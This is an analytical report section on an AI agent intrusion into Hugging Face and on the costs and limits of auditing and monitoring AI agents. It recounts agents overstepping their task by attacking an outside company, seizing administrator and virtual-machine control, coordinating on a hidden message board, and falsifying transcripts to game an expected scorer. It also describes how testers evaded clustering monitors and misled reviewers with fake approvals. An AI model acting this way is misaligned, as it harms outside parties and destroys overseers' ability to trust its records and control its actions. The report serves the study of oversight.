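### Times, topics and assignments

The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when each action took place. They found points where an agent happened to see the time, for example in a web server's reply, and spaced the steps between those points evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and, ten steps later, 10:20, they would place the fifth step at 10:10.

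The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighboring ones. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so most tests had a close neighbor to rely on, and the method does worse in long gaps. One agent appeared to have falsified its transcript before the message board existed, which the investigators think is a mistake in their data.

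Few messages could be understood without knowing what the agent was doing at the time. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in sections, pick out the most important messages the agent had written or read, and briefly explain each one. By matching messages written with messages read, they could see which agent had influenced which. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages by project. The investigators merged two categories, attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with transcripts, because Terra was so unreliable at telling them apart. The resulting database has about 110,000 messages, more than the board itself holds, probably because it includes many that agents tried and failed to post.

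Tracing messages in this way showed that one agent had taken over the research of the board's founder and become a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

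### What one transcript would have shown

A monitor reading these transcripts one at a time would have found plenty to flag. Agents often noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI estimates that its present transcript monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. At the time, that monitoring mainly covered internal coding work, not research runs like these. OpenAI also made the estimate with hindsight, which tends to make monitoring look more effective than it would have been. Even so, the incident is poor evidence that reviewing episodes one at a time misses harm spread over many agents, because many of the episodes looked bad on their own.

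Reading the transcripts together still showed much that no single transcript could. An agent may suspect that its task is impossible, but someone who reads only that agent's transcript can't tell whether the agent is right. OpenAI compared many attempts and found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board, so removing them would have removed most of the reason for the board.

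Some agents also risked failing their own task to find something out for the others. In a single transcript, this looks like an agent breaking its own tools and then stopping. Seven agents stopped in one five-minute period, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. They had probably volunteered for the same risky experiment, though the investigators did not confirm this. An auditor would need to see the messages asking for volunteers to distinguish these stops from ordinary crashes.

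Somebody also has to put the records together and act on what they show. OpenAI's early records were accurate enough, but nobody put them together. An OpenAI team noticed activity on an earlier message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

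### Ninety-six altered transcripts

In 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that the agent had falsified an entry. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests.

The agents wanted to deceive the scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. OpenAI had not set up any such check. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering, or around 50 percent under a looser definition. The agents reasoned very little about hiding anything from people. Still, their belief that someone would audit the transcripts gave them a reason to falsify those records, and a company that grades agents on their transcripts may create the same incentive.

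The 7 percent figure is probably too low. The search missed some known cases, including one by the board's founder, and an earlier search for deception had not picked up this kind of falsification. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler changes. They argue that agents were unlikely to go straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, so the search should have turned up some cases in between. That is reasonable, but it assumes that their search would have detected such cases.

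OpenAI's report seems to contradict the finding, stating that none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in the transcripts themselves, and they guess that a scoring model would have used those same transcripts if OpenAI had run one. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different recording, or if OpenAI was describing training runs and not the July attack. Neither report resolves this, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's text before publication.

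### Signing, storing and recording twice

If the 96 transcripts had been signed, they would all have passed verification despite the false entries, because those entries were already false when the recorder received them. The agents' own signatures had the same limit. On 13 July, 19 agents published keys on the board and signed 429 messages. Other agents could then check who had written a message, but not whether it was right. Agents had often posted confident mistakes, such as wrong predictions of when their containers would reset.

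Storing the logs out of the agents' reach was more useful. Agents edited log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the actual transcripts through a separate mechanism. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in those transcripts.

The investigators are less sure about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by then agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so they could have deleted or rewritten messages. The investigators saw agents try this and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by sending each message to separate storage as it arrived.

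Separate storage protects records only once they reach it, so to catch an entry that was false from the start, a company needs a second recording of the same event, made at a point the agent doesn't control. A sensor on the host machine could log which programs ran, and a network gateway could log which addresses they contacted. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the sensor logged a different one, the auditor knows that something is wrong, even if she doesn't yet know which record is false. In July, some agents took control of the virtual machine around their container, so the second recorder has to be outside the virtual machine too. OpenAI is adding sensors on host machines, though it describes their purpose as detecting intrusions, not checking transcripts.

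For change 83 in the sales-report example, the test server's history is better evidence of the failures than the transcript, because the agent did not write the history.

### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from its own side, without the agents' reasoning. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran AI analysts over more than 17,000 logged events and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

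The disclosure calls these events the full log of the attacker's actions, but the longer timeline that Hugging Face released on 28 July covers only the actions that the company was "able to recover", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) calls this timeline extremely detailed. It includes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company sorted into about 6,280 groups. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The records came from logs on an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, so actions that this sandbox did not log may be missing.

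Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the intruder wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI analyst label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The motive affects the remedy, because removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have stopped an agent looking for the scorer's code.

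Neither company could have connected the two investigations from its logs alone. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

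That match is strong evidence because the two sets of records had different owners and an agent would have had to falsify both. Agreement between OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood report is weaker evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report, so some statements in both may come from a single source.

### An analyst that makes excuses

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attacking agents used the same model. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of that by hand.

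The investigators caught some of the analysts' errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the earlier analysis might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the action.

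The investigators worry that such analysts made the agents' behavior look better than it was, or their teamwork more impressive. They didn't notice any analyst lying to them, but they can't rule it out, because they aren't confident they would have noticed. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have covered this much material in six days.

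As in code review, the same model may repeat its mistakes when asked for a second opinion. An auditor could choose to use another developer's model, as Hugging Face did out of necessity. She could also insert false entries into copies of some transcripts and count how many the analyst finds. The METR and Redwood report doesn't include such a test, so nobody knows what share of the falsified entries its search found.

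### Whose investigation it was

OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood investigated, supplied the data and could cut the text. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but that made little difference to the data. The limit matters especially for whether the records can be trusted, because the investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents gained control of a large part of the research environment and had their best opportunity to tamper with records.

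METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and they made changes in response. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth roughly $400,000. They stand by their claims and conclusions, and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

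There is some evidence that OpenAI did not control the conclusions. The report's explanation of why the agents attacked differs from the one in OpenAI's own report, and it publishes the falsified transcripts that OpenAI's report appears to deny. The investigators also showed that their first set of transcripts was inadequate and eventually got a far better one, but getting it required OpenAI's consent. They had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. OpenAI agreed to provide most of what they wanted only on 14 August, after its own test had confirmed the gap.

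METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind before the work began. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of the proposal's questions: whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. On the third question, OpenAI's report attributes the secret message boards to training that rewarded models for working together, but no outsider has checked that explanation against the training records.

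## What the measures cost and where they stop scaling

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used OpenAI's models to study about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI gave them this usage for free, and they valued it at roughly $400,000, or about $300 a transcript. At that rate, examining one transcript from each of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once would cost about $9 million. Few companies would pay that to audit ordinary work, so they have to choose cheaper checks and know what each one misses.

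The table compares the measures. Figures without a named source, here and below, are illustrative arithmetic from stated assumptions, not measurements.

| Measure | What it reads | How its cost grows | Human time | How late it detects a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of each change | One diff and whatever else the reviewer opens | In proportion to the changes | Minutes to hours per change, less with an AI reviewer | Before the merge |
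| Monitor for each episode | One transcript | In proportion to the agents' activity | Only for alerts | Seconds to about half an hour |
| Provenance records | Nothing until somebody asks | Storage in proportion to the work | Hours per investigation | Only after a suspicion |
| Cumulative diff | All net changes since the baseline | In proportion to the changes if the baseline moves, with their square if it doesn't | Hours to days per audit | Up to one audit interval, plus the audit |
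| Pooled logs | A score for every transcript, the text of a few | Nearly in proportion to the episodes with clustering, with their square without it | Only for alerts, mostly false ones when harm is rare | Once enough signals have arrived |
| Whole-codebase inspection | All present code | With the size of the codebase, and far faster for combinations | Triage of every finding | Up to one inspection interval, often months |
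| Limit on agent work | Nothing | In lost output | Setting the limit and its exceptions | Doesn't detect faults |

### Three ways to read a hundred changes

Suppose a careful person reads 400 lines an hour. Reviewing 100 changes of 200 lines each, one at a time, means reading 20,000 lines and takes 50 hours. If an auditor also reads the cumulative diff after every ten changes, compared with the latest audited baseline, she reads ten more diffs of at most 2,000 lines each, which adds at most 50 hours.

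If she never moves the baseline and rereads the whole diff after every change, she reads 200 lines, then 400, then 600, and finally 20,000:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,010,000 lines

That would take her more than 2,500 hours. Doubling the number of changes doubles the reading under the other two plans but roughly quadruples it under this one.

At this size, even the wasteful plan is cheap if a model does the reading. At ten tokens a line and $4 per million input tokens, reading 20,000 lines costs 80 cents and reading 1,010,000 lines costs about $40. But after 10,000 changes, the wasteful plan costs about $400,000, compared with $80 for the other. An auditor can keep the work proportional to the number of changes by moving the baseline, or by always comparing with the version from a fixed number of changes earlier.

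### One pass, every pair, every triple

The company that He and colleagues studied had about 4 million lines of code in 2024 and 6.5 million in 2026. At 400 lines an hour, reading 6.5 million lines would take about 16,000 hours, or a year's work for eight people.

Suppose a model can hold one million tokens in its context, at the same price as before. The codebase is 65 million tokens long, so one pass fills 65 contexts and costs $260. To make sure that the model also sees every pair of distant places together, the company can cut the code into 130 parts, each half a context long, and have the model read all 8,385 pairs. For combinations of three places it needs 195 parts, each a third of a context long, and 1,216,865 triples. In general, checking combinations of *k* places costs

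$4 × C(65k, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of *m*.

| Reading plan | 4 million lines | 6.5 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | $160 | $260 |
| Every pair of half-context parts | about $12,600 | about $33,500 |
| Every triple of third-context parts | about $1.1 million | about $4.9 million |

The codebase grew by about 60 percent, but the cost of reading every combination of three places in it more than quadrupled. Reading every combination of four would cost about $744 million. If token prices fell to a tenth, it would still cost about $74 million, so cheaper models alone won't make exhaustive reading practical.

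Summaries are a way around this. If a model condenses every 1,000 lines into 100 tokens, the summaries of the whole codebase total 650,000 tokens. They fit into one context, and reading them together costs $2.60. The saving comes entirely from leaving out details that an auditor may need.

### What $260 doesn't buy

The $260 covers only feeding the code to a model once. To find faults, the model also has to reason, follow calls from file to file and run the program. The AI Cyber Challenge finalists spent just under $7 per thousand lines searching for faults. At that rate, 6.5 million lines would cost up to $45,000, more than 170 times as much as the single pass but still far less than the cost of 16,000 hours of an engineer's time.

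Someone also has to decide which findings matter. If the search raises one doubt for every 2,000 lines, people have 3,250 doubts to judge, which takes about 800 hours at 15 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that costs about $81,000, nearly twice as much as the search. Rereading the code with a cheaper model wouldn't reduce this cost, and might increase it by raising more doubts.

### Monitoring as a share of the work

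*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured what it costs to check coding agents while they work. A monitor reads the agent's last three steps at the fifth step of a run and every third step after that, and estimates how likely the run is to fail its final tests. If failure looks likely enough, the monitor stops the run to save money. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $28.44 for 425 runs, of which 306 would have succeeded.

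| Monitor | Cost of its checks | Share of the agent's cost | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 117% | 20.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $12.90 | 45% | 24.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $4.18 | 15% | 14.3% | 9.2% |
| Small trained models | $0.44 | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The most expensive monitor cost more than the work it checked, though this is at list prices without the usual discount for repeated input, so a company might pay less. The cheapest monitor cost almost nothing, but it let 95 percent of the failing runs continue. A more expensive monitor can judge runs better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work, Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best at telling failing runs from successful ones, and its checks cost 44.9 percent of what the runs would have cost without a monitor.

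These monitors predict failed tests, not misconduct or drift. Inexpensive monitors for misconduct or drift would be harder to train because there is much less data to learn from. The small models learned from 4,867 completed tasks that a program had already marked as passed or failed, but no program can mark past episodes as having contributed to a leak that opened months later. The small models also needed adjusting to each kind of work. With the same alarm threshold, they wrongly stopped 1.0 percent of Luna's successful runs on one benchmark and 27.8 percent on another with longer tasks.

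A monitor that ends failing runs early can pay for itself. Liang and colleagues show that it lowers the cost per solved task when

g > m + r

where *g* is the share of the agent's cost that it saves, *m* is its own cost as a share of the agent's, and *r* is the share of successful runs it wrongly stops. An audit for harm saves no computing, so the company has to weigh its cost against damage that may never happen.

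*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) describes a method that reads no text and takes even less computing. It predicts unauthorized actions from the numbers inside the agent's model while it runs. The paper reports that this takes about a hundred-millionth of the agent's computing, and a billionth of what a monitor needs to read the agent's reasoning. By those ratios, the text monitor uses roughly ten times as much computing as the agent. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which most customers of AI companies don't have. It also responds to the agent's belief that an action is unauthorized, so it would probably miss drift, in which the agent believes it is doing its job.

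Published monitoring costs range from almost nothing to several times the cost of the work. Anthropic cut its figure from 23 percent to about 1 percent, which shows that a monitor's design can matter as much as the price of the model. All of these monitors check one episode at a time, and their cost grows in proportion to the work.

### 450 million pairs

Comparing episodes with each other scales poorly. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic form about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion groups of three. If a program summarized each agent's current work in 1,000 tokens, having a model read every pair of summaries would cost about $3.6 million at $4 per million tokens, and the agents would have moved on to other work long before the model finished.

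Clustering avoids most of this, because a program compares each summary only with the center of each group. With 1,000 groups, that is 30 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly because they are only arithmetic. Groups of equal size would hold 30 agents each, for a total of 435,000 pairs within groups. A model could read all of those pairs for about $3,500, but it would read far fewer, because a monitor like that of Brown and colleagues calls the second model only when a group looks suspicious.

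With grouping, no model ever compares the other 99.9 percent of pairs. Dividing the work into *M* equal groups leaves about one pair in *M* to compare, so finer groups reduce the computation but separate more of the pieces that belong together. Six testers who knew how Brown and colleagues' monitor worked attacked it over two months and found that renaming files or using different words for the same task could scatter an attack over neighboring groups. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several related groups instead of one. This helps only when the pieces are fairly similar, and the three parts of the sales-report leak are not.

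Grouping a company's own agents by repository or ticket costs even less, but it misses combinations that cross those boundaries.

### 43,000 flags

Brown and colleagues' monitor refused 4.3 percent of harmless conversations at the setting that caught 85 percent of campaigns amid heavy traffic. That is 43,000 refusals per million harmless conversations, which would take a person almost 3,600 hours to review at five minutes each. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, only about one refusal in 4,300 would be correct, even if the monitor caught every harmful conversation.

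In that design a flag leads to an automatic refusal, so nobody has to read it. A company that audits its own agents would want somebody to read the flags, or at least a second model to discard most of them first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI of how much such filtering can remove. Of 10,000 actions by coding agents, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. A separate model reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agents found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

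The reviewing model refused 90.3 percent of test cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3 percent of those in which it followed planted instructions. But the reviewing model is never shown actions inside the restricted environment, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its aims.

Three questions per 10,000 actions is a light load for an engineer with a few agents. At that rate, the roughly one billion actions Anthropic's online monitor checked in August would produce about 300,000 questions in a month. OpenAI's transcript monitor raises fewer alerts, about seven a day. But if the filter doesn't improve, ten times as much agent work means ten times as many cases for people to review.

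When harmless traffic grows tenfold, the false positive rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the number of false alarms constant. In the earlier calculation, this means the company has to require a likelihood ratio about ten times as high, or about two more independent signals that each triple the odds. If traffic grows a thousandfold, it needs about six more signals instead of two. A long campaign may produce that many, but a leak made of three changes can't, so the leak gets harder to detect from logs alone as the amount of harmless work around it grows.

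### Spending a fixed audit budget

If a team can audit only 40 of its 100 changes, choosing them at random is a poor way to find the leak. The chance that changes 12, 47 and 83 are all among the 40 is

40/100 × 39/99 × 38/98 ≈ 6 percent

Suppose the 100 changes are spread evenly over 20 components. If the team picks eight components at random and reads every change in each, it still reads about 40 changes, but it has a 40 percent chance of reading all the changes to the reporting job. An auditor looking for combinations of changes should therefore sample whole components.

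Random audits are much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes using them to test whether people still understand the work they are responsible for. The auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, which may consist of hundreds of commits, and questions the people in charge of it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to display the work but not to answer the questions. If they fail, any release that depends on the work has to wait.

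If a share *f* of all such pieces would fail, the number of random audits needed for a probability *P* of seeing at least one failure is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up. With a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance. With 10 percent it takes 44 audits, and with 5 percent it takes 90. These numbers are the same for a company with a thousand pieces of work and one with a hundred thousand, so the audits don't have to multiply with the work. But if only one piece in 1,000 would fail, the same assurance takes 4,603 audits. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits at random and others by signs of risk.

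Risk alone is not the best guide to the second group. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes also considering whether a review can correct the error, how much harm the error would do and what the review costs. Suppose change A has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, but a reviewer would catch the fault only one time in ten. If the fault would cost $100,000 and the review takes five hours, each hour prevents $600 of expected damage. Change B has only a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but a reviewer would catch the fault eight times in ten. If that fault would cost $50,000 and the review takes one hour, the review prevents $4,000 of expected damage. In the paper's test, with enough capacity to review 20 percent of outputs, ranking by all these factors almost tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure and did better on another, under assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers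 can fix.

Other research addresses where to check. *BRA-Audit* (2026) describes a method for groups of agents that build on each other's output. It places a limited number of audits to minimize the unchecked material that flows into later work, which favors checking results that many other agents use. In a codebase, this would mean auditing a shared login library before a report that no other code depends on. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes extra test runs in situations that the agent often meets but existing logs barely cover. Its experiments used simple simulated worlds and a driving task, not coding agents.

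A company also has to decide which kinds of check to buy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this as a choice of the set of checks that maximizes

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

within the budget, where each *s* is the estimated strength of one chosen check. If *s* is the chance of catching a fault, the formula gives the chance that at least one check catches it. Suppose a cumulative diff takes six hours and catches half of the faults, a table of permissions takes two hours and catches 30 percent, and a log search takes two hours and catches 20 percent. With eight hours, the diff and the table together catch 65 percent, more than any other combination that fits. The formula multiplies the chances of missing a fault as if the checks were independent, which two checks by the same model probably aren't.

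The same paper recommends choosing at random which claims to check, because an agent that games its audits can ignore any check it can predict.

A random share also shows what the risk ranking misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a related approach from content moderation, in which a model's scores guide the sampling, a language model labels the sampled items, and statistical weights correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a monitor gives high scores to 10,000 of a million episodes. An auditor examines 1,000 random episodes with high scores and finds 50 bad ones, then examines 1,000 random episodes from the rest and finds one. Each episode in the first sample represents ten and each in the second represents 990, so she estimates 500 bad episodes with high scores and 990 with low ones. The monitor would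 be missing about two-thirds of the bad episodes. But the estimate of 990 is based on a single find, so the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 5,500.

There is little evidence yet on how well such schemes work for agents. *AgentSoV* (2026) notes that there is no dedicated benchmark for choosing where to place a limited number of monitors in a system of many agents.

### Who audits the auditor

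Most of these savings depend on models that read the work of other models. A company might then want a third model to check the second, a fourth to check the third, and so on. The cost of this needn't get out of hand. If each layer costs a share *r* of the layer below, all the layers together cost

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

times the original work. At 10 percent per layer the total is only 11 percent, however many layers there are. If each layer costs as much as the one below or more, as GPT-5.6 Sol's checks did, the total has no upper limit.

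Extra layers of monitoring help less when they share the same weaknesses. If one monitor misses 30 percent of faults, three independent monitors of that quality would together miss 2.7 percent, but three that all miss the same faults would still miss 30 percent. OpenAI's code reviewer shares a model with its code generator, and Trębacz acknowledges that there is no clean, direct way to measure whether the model learns to game its own checks. As an indirect sign, OpenAI compares how often authors change their code after a review comment. They did so after 46 percent of comments on changes written entirely by its agent, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes.

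A monitor also reads text written by the agent or an attacker, and that text can mislead it. Brown and colleagues' testers inserted fake approvals and fake monitor results into transcripts to mislead the second model. The defense caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82 percent. Testers at OpenAI also misled Auto-review into approving commands in some cases.

Planting known faults takes little effort and lets a company check a monitor without trusting another one. If the monitor finds all of 59 planted faults, the company can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of faults like these. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the monitor must find all of 299. The number of faults needed doesn't grow with the amount of agent work, but the company should repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor or the agents. The test is weak evidence of whether the monitor would catch combinations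 that nobody has thought of planting.

At some point, people have to decide what counts as a fault. In Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, auditors may use AI to navigate the material but must justify their opinions from their own understanding, and a review board oversees them. This ends the chain of models checking models, but it requires some of the company's scarcest people.

### Whether audits can keep pace

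Optimists point out that checking can take far less computing than doing the work. According to Trębacz, writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while finding a flaw usually takes only a few targeted tests. OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of the serious problems in a test set while using a small fraction of the tokens used to generate the code. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. If models get cheaper, reviewing will too, and companies can put some of the savings into more thorough audits.

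The same test contained only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many others the reviewer missed. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing power, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which is a concern for a company whose agents write most of the code.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the opposing case with an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check keeps widening. They expect companies to deploy unchecked work anyway, because each company gains from it while others bear part of the risk. They argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the models share blind spots.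 Their argument is theoretical, and it largely assumes that verification will continue to require human time, which optimists dispute.

Larger changes could widen the gap further. *NOVA* (2026) allows that checking effort may grow faster than the length of what is checked. If effort grew as length to the power 1.5, a change twice as long would take about 2.8 times as much effort. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers got more changes, and longer ones. If the median length is representative, each reviewer had about 3.5 times as many lines to review as before.

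The two sides are partly talking about different costs. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth and a company keeps spending the same amount on agents, which now do ten times as much work. Reading every change once costs the same as before. Comparing every pair of changes costs ten times as much, because there are about 100 times as many pairs, each at a tenth of the price. If the share of cases that need a person stays the same, people have ten times as many cases to judge. Optimists therefore have a strong case that reading every change will stay affordable, but a weak one for exhaustive comparison. For human review to keep up, filters would have to improve as fast as the work grows, and the published figures don't yet show whether they can do that without missing more harm.

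Companies can also cause the shortage themselves. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that they often budget for AI licenses before they budget for checking the results. It predicts that they will automate evidence collection for low-risk changes and reserve people for risky ones, rather than hire reviewers without limit.

Even the present supply of reviewers may shrink. Catalini and colleagues warn that when agents take over junior engineers' tasks, fewer people gain the experience they need to check such work later. Bodkin and colleagues cite other researchers' randomized experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading the code and finding bugs, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time.
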